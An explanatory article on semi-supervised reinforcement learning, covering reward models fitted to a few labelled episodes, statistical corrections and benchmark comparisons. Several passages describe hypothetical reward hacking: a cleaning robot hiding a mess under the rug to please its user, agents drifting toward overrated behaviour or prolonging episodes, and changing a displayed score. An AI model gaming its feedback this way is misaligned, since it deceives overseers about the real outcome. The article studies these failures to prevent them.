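# Supervised reward learning as a baseline for semi-supervised reinforcement learning

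## The problem: learning when most episodes show no reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each timestep, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a numerical score for the result. An episode is one complete run at the task, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Training adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the expected return.

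Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the agent sees every reward. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent sees its reward on only a few episodes, but its performance counts on all of them. The simplest way to learn from the other episodes is supervised reward learning, which fits a model to the rewards the agent has seen and uses it to estimate the rest.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) uses a fictional office-cleaning robot to show why someone might train an agent when most episodes show no reward. The true reward is something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the result in detail for a few hours, and nobody can do that for every training run. It is easier to check whether the user looks pleased on walking in, or whether any dirt is visible on the floor, but these proxies usually, not always, agree with the true reward.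 For example, the floor may be spotless even though the robot threw out someone's phone with the candy wrappers. Asking people whether they have lost anything would catch this mistake, but the robot can't ask after every run.

Amodei and colleagues call the wider difficulty scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system well when it is impractical to evaluate everything it does carefully. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing their paper on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) wrote that a system that learns from human feedback has to use it efficiently because "asking too often would be annoying."

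### The setting, defined

Amodei and colleagues define semi-supervised reinforcement learning as a setting where the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of timesteps or episodes but is evaluated on the reward from all of them. Suppose the agent runs $N$ episodes with returns $G_1, \ldots, G_N$. It has a full record of the states and actions in every episode, but it has the reward only for the labelled ones. The goal is still to maximise the expected return over all episodes, so a robot that cleaned properly only on the days of the detailed inspection would score badly.

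A hidden reward is different from a reward of zero. In a game that gives points only at the end, the agent sees zeros until then, and each zero is the true reward for that step. In an unlabelled episode, the agent sees no reward value at all. Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, illustrate the distinction with a human supervisor who leaves the room. The agent stops receiving rewards, but the task is the same, and the supervisor would give the same rewards if present. Their formal model represents an unobserved reward with a special symbol, distinct from any number.

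They also show when the problem becomes impossible to solve. Suppose an agent must choose between three directions, one leading to a snake, one to gold bars, and one to either a snake or a treasure chest, and can never observe the outcome of the third. It cannot learn whether to go that way, however much it practises. Kazemipour and colleagues have their agent assume the worst about any reward that stays hidden after enough attempts. Labelling whole episodes at random avoids this problem in principle, since anything the agent keeps doing will eventually turn up in a labelled episode, though this can take a long time. If one episode in ten is labelled, an event that happens once in a thousand episodes is labelled about once in ten thousand.

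Other papers divide labelled from unlabelled experience differently. *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Finn, Yu and colleagues, 2016), which presented the first practical algorithm for the problem with large neural networks, splits it by situation. Its example is a car that learns to drive with rewards on closed courses and without them on highways and city streets. The car can practise on the closed courses indefinitely, so its labelled experience is limited in variety rather than amount. Formally, both sets of situations come from one distribution, but in the simulated tasks the unlabelled situations were usually harder. For example, a jumping robot received rewards with a 0.2-metre wall, then had to learn to clear a 0.5-metre wall without them. A reward model must then extrapolate from the easier situations to the harder ones, whereas labelling random episodes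 keeps providing new labels for the agent's current behaviour.

### Random labels and active querying

The episodes that show their reward are either selected at random (random labels) or chosen by the agent (active querying). Amodei and colleagues thought active querying was more interesting, and they wanted the agent to keep both its requests and its total training time low.

Choosing well is a problem of its own. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper that first appeared at a 2016 workshop, charge the agent a fixed cost $c$ each time it looks at a reward. Its objective is total reward minus total query cost, and the rewards it never looks at still count. They begin with the simplest case, a multi-armed bandit, in which the agent picks one of several options in each of $n$ rounds and each option has an unknown average payoff. If $\mu^*$ is the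 average payoff of the best option, $R_t$ the reward in round $t$, and $Q_t$ equals 1 when the agent pays to look and 0 otherwise, then the expected loss against always choosing the best option is

$$\text{Regret}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}(\mu^* - R_t + cQ_t)\right].$$

In an ordinary bandit, worst-case regret over $n$ rounds grows like $n^{1/2}$. If the agent must pay to see each reward, it grows like $n^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, that is roughly 10,000 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants. The difference arises when two options are nearly equally good. An ordinary agent loses little while it works out which is better, because both give about the same reward, but an agent that pays to see rewards loses the full query cost on every comparison. The best plan is to query for a while and then stop for good, but it is hard to know when to stop.

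In longer tasks, the agent can be more selective about which rewards it queries. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing the reward of that position would change no decision, and the agent has no reason to ask for it. The agent can also learn how its actions change the world without querying any rewards, and use that knowledge to decide which ones to query. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2018) adds that a human need not provide a reward the agent can already predict, which connects querying with supervised reward learning.

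All this assumes that the agent can always get the reward by requesting it. Kazemipour and colleagues object that in many real tasks it can't, because a supervisor may be absent in the evening, for example.

More recent work often starts from a fixed set of recorded experience and studies which parts to label. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, let the learner reveal the rewards of a limited number of states. Even a small problem is too big to search exhaustively, since there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to pick 20 states out of 100. They compare against uniform random choice and find it surprisingly effective in some cases, because states that rarely occur in the data can still be worth labelling. Their learner does not fit a reward model to the labels it obtains. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement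 Learning under Limited Feedback*, do fit one, and they point out that earlier work on reward models for partly labelled recordings took the labelled part as given.

### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano, then at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed the problem in May 2016 in an informal essay, "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning". A month later he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper discusses the same problem in its fifth section, on scalable oversight, and acknowledges in a footnote that the discussion draws heavily on his essay.

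Christiano wanted such a method so that a reward signal could be information about good behaviour rather than its definition. Suppose a user presses a button whenever the agent has done well. In ordinary reinforcement learning the press is the reward, so one way of getting the button pressed is as good as another. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the true reward comes from a slow and careful evaluation of a few episodes, and on the others the agent has the button to go by. The agent can learn from the evaluated episodes when a press predicts a good evaluation, and a press is useful only to the extent that it does.

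Amodei and colleagues make a similar argument about a robot that hides a mess under the rug. Hiding the mess may please the user, but it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward, so the robot should learn to avoid it. They also suggest that such an agent has an incentive to be open about what it is doing, because honest feedback that is easy to get helps it predict the real reward. The argument holds only if the inspection includes looking under the rug.

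A year later, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) applied the same idea to the reward functions that designers write. It treats the written function as evidence of what the designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. Its agent has to infer the true objective without ever seeing it, whereas a semi-supervised agent sometimes sees the true reward and can check its guesses against it.

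### Four ways to use the unlabelled episodes

Amodei and colleagues list four approaches:

- Supervised reward learning trains a model to predict the reward, for each timestep or for a whole episode, and uses the predictions on unlabelled episodes, with less weight on them than on known rewards.
- Semi-supervised or active reward learning trains the same kind of model with help from the unlabelled data, or lets the agent ask for the rewards of events that look important.
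- Unsupervised value iteration uses the transitions in unlabelled episodes, meaning the record of which state followed which action, to improve the agent's estimates of how much reward lies ahead.
- Unsupervised model learning uses those transitions to improve the agent's model of its environment, if it plans with one.

The last two approaches work because an unlabelled episode lacks only the reward. The value of an action is the immediate reward plus the value of wherever the action leads, and an unlabelled episode still shows where the action led. The immediate reward must come from another source. By learning more about the building, the robot can discover that a certain door leads to the kitchen, but not whether the user wants the kitchen cleaned. These approaches therefore complement a reward model more than they compete with it.

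### Two meanings of "baseline"

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the baseline for this problem is labelled-only training: ignore the unlabelled episodes and run an ordinary algorithm on the rest. The paper predicts that this will generally be very slow. Supervised reward learning appears there as the first proposed improvement on the baseline, and Christiano expected it to be the simplest approach to get working. (The same passage also mentions policy gradient methods "with a strong baseline". That is a separate technical term for an estimate of the return that the algorithm subtracts to reduce noise.)

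Later researchers used supervised reward learning as a baseline for their own methods. Finn and colleagues compared their algorithm with a policy trained only where rewards were available, and with a policy trained on the predictions of a fitted reward function, which they call reward regression. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used the same two baselines on recorded data, calling them "No Sharing" and "Reward Predictor". One of their tests, with a simulated hopping robot, had 10,000 labelled transitions and a million unlabelled ones.

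A method that beats labelled-only training has made some use of the unlabelled episodes, but it must also beat supervised reward learning to show that it gets more from them than simply predicting the missing rewards would. Both papers also include runs with access to the true reward in every episode, to indicate how much performance is lost when labels are missing.

### The proposed tests, and a price for feedback

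Amodei and colleagues first propose a deliberately easy experiment. An agent learns a standard control task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart or swinging a pendulum upright, but sees the reward on only a random 10% of episodes. The goal is for it to learn nearly as quickly as if it saw the reward every time. Amodei and colleagues thought success quite likely because the rewards in these tasks are so simple.

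The next proposed test is Atari games, where the agent should be able to learn from a handful of true rewards by using the score on the screen. The games can be made harder in ways that resemble real oversight. The agent might be able to change the displayed score without changing the real one, have to pause the game to see the displayed score, or have to use rougher cues such as sounds. With active querying, it might need to ask only a few well-chosen questions, such as how many points it earned on the frame where an enemy ship blew up. Later proposed tasks, such as robot locomotion and industrial control, have much more complex rewards, which a person could supply directly if the agent needs few enough of them.

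Comparing methods on such tests requires deciding how heavily to count feedback. Christiano's essay offers $N + 1000F$ as an example, where $N$ is the number of episodes the agent runs and $F$ the number on which it receives feedback, so one label counts as much as a thousand episodes. Krueger and colleagues also penalize feedback, but they subtract the penalty from the reward the agent earns, so poor performance during learning lowers the score. Christiano's measure counts only episodes and labels, and it makes most sense as a measure of what it takes to reach some fixed level of skill.

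Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary algorithm needs 2,000 labelled episodes to learn to balance the pole.

| Training | Episodes ($N$) | Labels ($F$) | $N + 1000F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on every episode | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,002,000 |
| Reward on 10%, labelled-only training | 20,000 | 2,000 | 2,020,000 |
| Reward on 10%, unlabelled episodes used imperfectly | 6,000 | 600 | 606,000 |
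| Reward on 10%, unlabelled episodes used perfectly | 2,000 | 200 | 202,000 |

Labelled-only training saves nothing, because it still needs 2,000 labels and has to run 18,000 more episodes to get them. The method in the third row takes three times as many episodes as an agent with full feedback but costs less than a third as much. An episode costs 1,001 units when every episode has a label and 101 on average when one in ten does, so a learner on 10% labels costs less overall if it needs fewer than about 9.9 times as many episodes. Labels account for most of the cost until fewer than one episode in a thousand has one.

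## How supervised reward learning works

Training alternates between fitting a reward model and improving the policy. One round has five steps:

1. Run the current policy for $N$ episodes, record every state and action, and reveal the reward on a random $n$ of them.
2. Fit the reward model to all the labelled episodes collected so far.
3. Predict the return of each unlabelled episode.
4. Update the policy on the true and predicted returns together.
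5. Repeat with the new policy, which produces new episodes and new labels.

Step 2 is ordinary regression. Let $\tau_i$ be the record of states and actions in episode $i$, $G_i$ its true return, and $\hat G_\phi(\tau_i)$ the model's prediction. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\phi$ to minimise the average squared error over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of labelled episodes:

$$\ell(\phi) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{D}} \left(G_i - \hat G_\phi(\tau_i)\right)^2.$$

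A reward is a single number, so it can be easier to learn than the workings of the environment. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a synthetic control task. Ten times as many reward labels cut the reward model's squared error about ninefold, while ten times as much data on state transitions cut the error in predicting the next state by only about a fifth. The test favoured reward learning because the reward model had the same architecture as the true reward function.

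For step 4, the simplest choice is a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE. If $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, the method moves $\theta$ in the direction

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde G_i\, S_i, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t}),$$

where $\tilde G_i$ is the true return of a labelled episode and the predicted return of an unlabelled one. $S_i$ is the change in parameters that makes the actions of episode $i$ more likely, so the update favours whatever the agent did in episodes with high returns. Replacing $G_i$ with $\tilde G_i$ is the only difference from ordinary REINFORCE.

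### Scoring steps or whole episodes

Amodei and colleagues let the model predict either the reward at each timestep or the return of the whole episode. If the labels give a reward for every step, a 200-step episode supplies 200 training examples. The update can also credit each action with only the rewards that come after it. Suppose the cleaning robot breaks a vase and then empties a bin. With step-by-step rewards, the penalty for the vase counts against breaking it but not against emptying the bin. A single return for the episode treats both actions alike, so the agent needs many episodes to tell them apart.

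Small errors at each step can add up. If the model is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ on one step, and each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, then by Timor and colleagues' bound the error in the return is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 per step could shift the return by as much as 1.

Someone also has to provide a score for every step. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) point out that in driving and robotics it is easier to judge a whole episode as good or bad than to score each step. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how those judgments arise, an agent can learn from one judgment per episode.

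A learner can sometimes recover the rewards for single steps from the totals. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (2020) does this with least squares, treating each return as a sum of unknown rewards, one for every time the agent took a given action in a given state. If mopping one room and emptying one bin earns 3 points, and mopping two rooms and emptying one bin earns 5, then mopping a room is worth 2 points and emptying a bin is worth 1. The method can't separate the rewards for two actions that always occur together. It also assumes that the return is a sum of this kind, which may not be true of a user's opinion of the whole office.

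### An earlier version with human ratings

Amodei and colleagues cite one earlier study of this approach, *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014), in which a person supplied the rewards to teach a robot hand to pick up a small cardboard box filled with metal bars. A good reward function for grasping is hard to write, but a person can easily rate a grasp after seeing it.

The reward model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a variance, which grows as a grasp becomes less similar to those already rated. The model's only input was the force at each fingertip. After each round of 15 grasps, the robot requested a rating between −1,000 and 1,000 for a promising grasp if the variance of the model's prediction for it was high enough. The policy then learned from the model's predictions without giving less weight to uncertain ones, so the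 variance affected only which grasps the person rated.

The robot learned good grasps in all three trials of 150 grasps each, with the person rating 6, 12 and 27 grasps respectively. The third trial took more ratings because a thumb joint failed partway through, and the robot had to find another way to hold the box. With the reward model from the first trial, the robot then learned to grasp a wooden pestle without new ratings. With a hand-written reward based on the same forces, the robot also learned to lift the box, but not to keep it in its original orientation. These are only a few trials on one robot, and the researchers made the reward easier to learn by choosing a handful of informative measurements as the model's inputs.

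Daniel and colleagues also explain why the person must keep labeling attempts. Early attempts are mostly poor, so a model fitted only to them has no examples of good performance. They use slightly different terminology, calling their own method semi-supervised reward learning and using "supervised" for a system in which the person rates every attempt.

They chose ratings over comparisons because a comparison between two attempts gives only one bit of information. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions with the environment.

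### How much predictions add to a few labels

The value of a reward model is easiest to calculate when the task is estimating the current policy's average return, which is simpler than training. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 episodes and sees the reward on a random 100 of them, and the returns have a variance of 100. A reward model fixed in advance accounts for 80 of this variance. The other 20 is the variance of its errors, which are uncorrelated with its predictions.

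The average of the 100 labelled returns has a standard error of $\sqrt{100/100} = 1.0$, so it typically misses the policy's true expected return by about one point. With labels on all 1,000 episodes, the standard error would be $\sqrt{100/1000} = 0.32$. The average of the model's predictions on all 1,000 episodes has a standard error of $\sqrt{80/1000} = 0.28$, which is smaller only because predictions vary less than returns. If the model's predictions are 2 points too high on average, the estimate will be about 2 points too high, however many episodes the agent runs.

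The labelled episodes make it possible to correct this. The corrected estimate takes the average prediction over all episodes and adds the average labelled error, which is the amount by which the true return exceeds the prediction:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat G_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}}\left(G_i - \hat G_i\right).$$

A model that is 2 points too high raises the first term by 2 and lowers the second by 2 on average. The standard error is $\sqrt{80/1000 + 20/100} = 0.53$. Matching that without a model would take about 357 labels. With only 100 labels, unlimited unlabelled episodes would reduce the standard error to 0.45, equivalent to using 500 labels without a model.

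| Estimate of the average return | Standard error | Typical error if the model is 2 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 100 labels alone | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Predictions alone | 0.28 | 2.02 |
| True returns where known, predictions elsewhere | 0.29 | 1.82 |
| Predictions plus average labelled error | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Labels on all 1,000 episodes | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The third row corresponds to step 4 of the basic procedure. Using the true returns where they are available only reduces the bias from 2 to 1.8, because 90% of the returns are still predictions. The corrected estimate counts each labelled error ten times, once for its own episode and nine times for the unlabelled episodes it represents.

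The correction is a control variate, a standard way to reduce the noise in an estimate by using a related quantity whose average is known more precisely. If the 100 labelled episodes include too many that the model rates highly, the estimate from them is probably too high, so the formula lowers it.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used control variates to combine a few human judgments of computer-written text with automatic scores for all of it. They proved that no other unbiased estimator has a lower worst-case variance. With plenty of unlabelled cases, it reduces the number of judgments needed by a factor of

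$$\frac{1+\eta}{1-\rho^2+\eta},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the automatic score and true quality, and $\eta$ is the variance of the noise in human judgments divided by the variance of true quality. In the example with 1,000 episodes, $\rho^2 = 0.8$ and $\eta = 0$, so the factor is 5. On real summaries and answers to questions, Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7–13% of the cost, because the scores correlated poorly with human judgment and the judgments were noisy. For the overall quality of summaries, the noise was as large as the real variation, so even a perfect score could only have halved the number of judgments.

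In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the same idea into a general method for calculating confidence intervals, with no assumptions about how the model makes its predictions. Their version averages the predictions over only the 900 unlabelled episodes, which gives a standard error of 0.54 instead of 0.53.

A bad enough model can make the corrected estimate worse than labels alone. If the predictions in the example were just as variable but unrelated to the returns, the corrected estimate would have a standard error of 1.31. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by multiplying every prediction by a number $\lambda$ chosen from the data. The scaled predictions enter the formula once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives the average of the labels.

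### Which labels can correct the model

The model's average error on the labelled episodes is a fair estimate of its average error on all the episodes only if the labelled ones are a random sample. Suppose all the labels came from an earlier policy's episodes, on which the model was right on average, and the current policy has since found behaviour that the model overrates by 2 points. The average error on the old labels is zero, so the corrected estimate is still 2 points too high. Old labels are useful for fitting the model, but the correction needs labels from the current policy's episodes.

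Episodes can have different probabilities of being labelled, as long as those probabilities are known. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) divides the error on each labelled case by the probability of labelling that case. If the agent requests the reward on half of its promising episodes and on one in twenty of the others, an error counts twice in the first group and twenty times in the second. Weighting cannot correct for episodes that have no chance of being labelled.

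Statisticians call this combination of a model and weighted errors doubly robust because it is unbiased if either the model or the probabilities are correct, as *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) explains. In the experiments in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015), it evaluated policies better than either a reward model or weighting alone, and its advantage was even greater when it was used to choose a policy.

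The model must also not be trained on the labels used to correct it, because it will fit those labels unusually well. In the extreme case of linear regression with a constant term, the average error on the training data is always exactly zero, so the correction would do nothing. Setting some labels aside solves this but leaves fewer for training. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) instead trains several models on different parts of the labelled data and checks each one on the part it did not see. This uses every label for both training and correction, and it gave consistently more precise estimates than a single split.

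### What prediction errors do to the policy

REINFORCE's update is also an average over episodes, so the same correction applies to it:

$$\hat g_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat G_i S_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\text{labelled}}\left(G_i-\hat G_i\right)S_i.$$

*A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses a related formula to combine a few samples that are hard to obtain with many less accurate ones that are easy to obtain. It proves that the result is unbiased and has lower variance whenever the two kinds of sample are correlated.

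Some errors matter less for improving a policy than for evaluating it. Timor and colleagues show that if $B(\theta)$ is the average amount by which the model overrates the policy's episodes, using the model's predictions throughout without correction changes the expected update from $g$ to $g + \nabla_\theta B(\theta)$. If the model overrates every episode by 2 points, $B$ is the same for every policy, so its gradient is zero. But if it overrates by 2 points only the episodes in which the robot hides a mess under the rug, the update encourages hiding messes as if it earned 2 points. Even a constant error at each step can do harm when episodes vary in length. If the model overrates each step by 0.1 points, the agent learns to prolong the episode.

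Timor and colleagues also show that independent random errors that average zero add variance but no bias, and the variance shrinks as the agent runs more episodes. A fitted model's errors are seldom like this, because the model makes the same mistake every time it scores the same behaviour. New labels can correct that mistake, but running more episodes does not.

### Weighting and uncertainty

Amodei and colleagues ask for "some appropriate weighting or uncertainty estimate" to reflect lower confidence in predicted rewards, but do not specify one.

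One option is to count each unlabelled episode as a fraction $w$ of a labelled one. Setting $w = 0$ gives labelled-only training, and $w = 1$ gives the basic procedure. A smaller $w$ reduces the bias from the model but increases the variance, since the estimate depends more on the few labels. In the worked example, where the model is 2 points too high, the best $w$ is about 0.03 and gives a typical error of 0.90, only slightly better than the 1.0 from labels alone. Finding the best $w$ also requires knowing the size of the bias. Unlike $w$, the weight $\lambda$ in *PPI++* affects only the variance.

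Another option is to subtract a penalty for uncertainty, and train the policy on

$$\hat G_i - \kappa u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is the estimated uncertainty of the prediction and $\kappa$ sets the degree of caution. This deliberately biases the estimates downwards for unfamiliar behaviour. It offsets the danger that the policy will drift towards episodes the model overrates, but it also discourages behaviour that is unfamiliar and good. It does not reduce the variance, and errors in $u_i$ can add to it. Kazemipour and colleagues' rule of assuming the worst about rewards that stay hidden is an extreme form of the same caution.

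Both options need a measure of uncertainty. A Gaussian process provides one, but an ordinary neural network outputs only a prediction. A common solution is to train several networks on the same labels from different random starting points and measure how much their predictions differ. If three models predict returns of 9, 12 and 15, the average is 12 and the standard deviation is 3, so with $\kappa = 1$ the policy trains on a return of 9. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) trains three reward models this way and has the robot seek more human feedback where their predictions differ.

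Averaging several models reduces the variance from randomness in training but does not remove any bias they share. If no labelled episode includes a mess under the rug, all the models may confidently score the room as clean.

### The resemblance to a policy-gradient baseline

Amodei and colleagues thought supervised reward learning might be "eminently feasible" because many reinforcement learning methods already fit similar estimators. Their example is a policy-gradient method with a strong baseline. They cite *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), in which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues trained neural networks to predict future reward while teaching simulated robots to run and stand up.

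Such a baseline, $b(s)$, predicts the return that will follow from state $s$. The method subtracts it from the return the agent actually received and multiplies $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ by the difference. If the baseline is 10 and the return is 13, the action did better than expected and becomes more likely. Even a badly wrong baseline adds no bias, because its average effect on the update is

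$$b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A poor baseline only makes the updates noisier, provided that it ignores the action and the true return is known. In an unlabelled episode the true return is unknown, so the reward model's estimate has to replace it, and any error that depends on the agent's actions directly affects the update. A baseline could not replace the return, because it ignores the action and the average update would be zero. The resemblance between a baseline and a reward model supports Amodei and colleagues' view that fitting a reward model is practical, but a method that tolerates a bad baseline may still fail with a bad reward model.

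In Schulman and colleagues' method, a setting also called $\lambda$ controls how far the predicted value of later states replaces the rewards the agent went on to receive. At $\lambda = 1$, the predictions serve only as a baseline and cause no bias. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces variance, but inaccurate predictions can then bias the update. Schulman and colleagues call bias "more pernicious" than variance because it can make an algorithm settle on a poor policy even with unlimited data.

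*ABC* (2026) compares two uses of a learned estimate of future reward in training language models on mathematics problems. In the first, the estimate serves as a control variate alongside the real reward, and the update stays unbiased. In the second, the real reward affects the policy only through the estimate, and performance depends heavily on the estimate's quality.

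## Where predicted rewards go wrong

Supervised reward learning assumes that a model fitted to labelled episodes also predicts rewards accurately in unlabelled ones. When the labelled episodes are chosen at random from those of the current policy, the two groups differ only by chance. Most published comparisons test the method under harder conditions, because their labelled experience comes from an easier version of the task, a different policy or one half of a room.

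### Harder versions of the same task

Finn and colleagues trained simulated robots that received rewards only in the easier versions of each task. One robot had to steer around an obstacle whose height it could not observe. The obstacle was 0.2 units high in the version with rewards and 0.5 in the version without. A two-link arm had to bring its tip to a target, and the arm could be up to 100 times heavier in the versions without rewards. The third robot, a simplified cheetah, had to jump over the low and high walls described earlier.

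Their own method, S3G (semi-supervised skill generalization), infers the reward from behaviour. It trains one policy in the labelled versions of the task and treats that policy's runs as demonstrations. It then runs a second policy in the unlabelled versions. S3G fits a reward function that scores the demonstrations above the second policy's runs, trains the second policy on that function, and repeats both steps. The unlabelled runs therefore help shape the reward function, whereas reward regression uses only labelled experience to fit it.

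The table gives success rates over a range of settings that includes both the labelled and the unlabelled versions.

| Task | Labelled-only | Reward regression | S3G | True reward everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 65% | 29% | 79% | 36% |
| Two-link arm | 75% | 60% | 98% | 80% |
| Half-cheetah | 56% | 73% | 79% | 86% |

In a fourth task, the arm had to find its target from a camera image. Labelled-only training succeeded 69% of the time, S3G 92%, and training with the true reward 100%. S3G again did better than reward regression.

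Reward regression did worse than labelled-only training on two tasks, although it had more experience to learn from. On the obstacle task, prediction errors explain little of the gap, because even a policy trained with the true reward everywhere succeeded only 36% of the time. Finn and colleagues suggest that the true reward is not always the best one to train on when experience is limited, and that S3G's inferred reward guided the robot better along the way. Bad predictions are a clearer cause on the arm task, where training with the true reward did 5 points better than labelled-only training and training with the predicted reward did 15 points worse. On the cheetah task, regression recovered 17 of the 30 points that separated labelled-only training from training with the true reward.

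None of the labels came from the heaviest arms, whereas labeling a random 10% of episodes would have produced some from the start.

### Filling in zeros

Yu and colleagues compared reward prediction with giving every unlabelled transition a reward of zero, a method that looks certain to fail. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from stored experience. For the hopping robot and for a four-legged "ant" in a maze, the labelled data were 10,000 transitions from an expert. For a robot arm that opens and closes doors and drawers, the unlabelled data for each task came from the other tasks.

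| Task and unlabelled data | Labelled-only | Predicted rewards | Zeros | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random behaviour | 77.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 86.1 |
| Hopper, mediocre behaviour | 77.1 | 51.7 | 64.4 | 64.6 |
| Ant, medium maze | 17.2 | 0.0 | 82.7 | 83.1 |
| Ant, large maze | 0.7 | 0.0 | 33.1 | 50.2 |
| Doors and drawers, average | 33.4 | 41.0 | 56.4 | 59.4 |

Training on zeros beat training on predicted rewards in every row, but the last average includes a task where predicted rewards did much better. The agent trained on predicted rewards succeeded at closing a door 99.3% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the agent trained on zeros. Their success rates at opening the door were 0% and 51.9%, respectively.

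Zeros do no harm when labels are spread evenly. Suppose a random fraction $f$ of transitions have labels, and action $a$ in state $s$ earns an average reward $r(s,a)$. After zero-filling, the average reward in the data is

$$f \cdot r(s,a) + (1-f)\cdot 0 = f\,r(s,a).$$

Filling in zero for missing rewards multiplies every policy's expected return by $f$, the fraction of steps that are labelled, so the best policy stays the same. With one label in ten, policies worth 50 and 40 appear to be worth 5 and 4. If episodes vary in length, the fill-in value must be exactly zero for this to hold. Filling in −1 would also penalize the agent for every unlabelled step, which could teach it to end episodes early.

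Zero-filling preserves the best policy but does not necessarily speed up learning. In REINFORCE, an episode with a return of zero adds nothing to the sum, so setting the rewards of randomly chosen episodes to zero gives exactly $f$ times the labelled-only update. Zero-filling can help only a method that learns from the transitions themselves, by passing value back from each state to the ones before it. The zeros also add noise. With one label in ten, a reward that is always 1 becomes data with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3, whereas a reward model could learn the correct value from a few labels.

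Treating missing rewards as zero can rank mediocre behaviour above good behaviour when the two are labelled at different rates. If good behaviour earns 10 but is labelled only 10% of the time, and mediocre behaviour earns 5 and is labelled 90% of the time, their average rewards become 1 and 4.5.

Yu and colleagues varied the quality of the hopper data to see when giving unlabelled data zero rewards fails. With 10,000 labelled and 990,000 unlabelled transitions from the same expert, which is close to the even case, zeros scored 108.4 and true rewards 112.3. Zeros clearly failed when the labelled data was mediocre and the unlabelled data was random, scoring 9.9, compared with 28.7 for labelled-only training and 38.9 for true rewards. With expert labelled data and mediocre unlabelled data, zeros also scored below labelled-only training, but true rewards did equally badly, so the added data caused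 the loss. Yu and colleagues also expect zeros to fail when there is not much more unlabelled than labelled data.

Their remedy is to keep only the unlabelled transitions whose future reward is high by a cautious estimate. This raised the score in the failed case from 9.9 to 33.2.

They attribute the weakness of predicted rewards to overestimates. A reward model can overrate a transition, and training then steers the policy towards it. A zero label can't overrate a transition if no true reward is negative. However, in every comparison, the reward model scored data from a different source than its training data, so the results do not show that zeros beat predictions when the labelled episodes are chosen at random.

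Some of these benchmarks may also depend very little on rewards. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and Kolobov, 2023) found that offline methods often produce good policies even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. These methods are pessimistic about behaviour outside the stored data, so the agent learns to stay close to that data, which is enough if the data mostly show competent behaviour. An agent that learns by trial and error in its environment lacks this protection against wrong rewards.

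### Replies to the zero-filling result

*The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) supports using reward models if their predictions are cautious. It proves that filling in missing rewards with zeros introduces an error that does not shrink with more data if the ratio of labelled to unlabelled data stays the same. The error is harmless when labels are evenly spread, because it scales every reward alike, but with uneven labels it can make the wrong policy rank highest however much data is added. The proposed method, PDS, fits a reward model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its predictions. Plain reward prediction generally did not match PDS even with larger networks, longer training or averages of ten models, so poor tuning does not explain the plain method's results.

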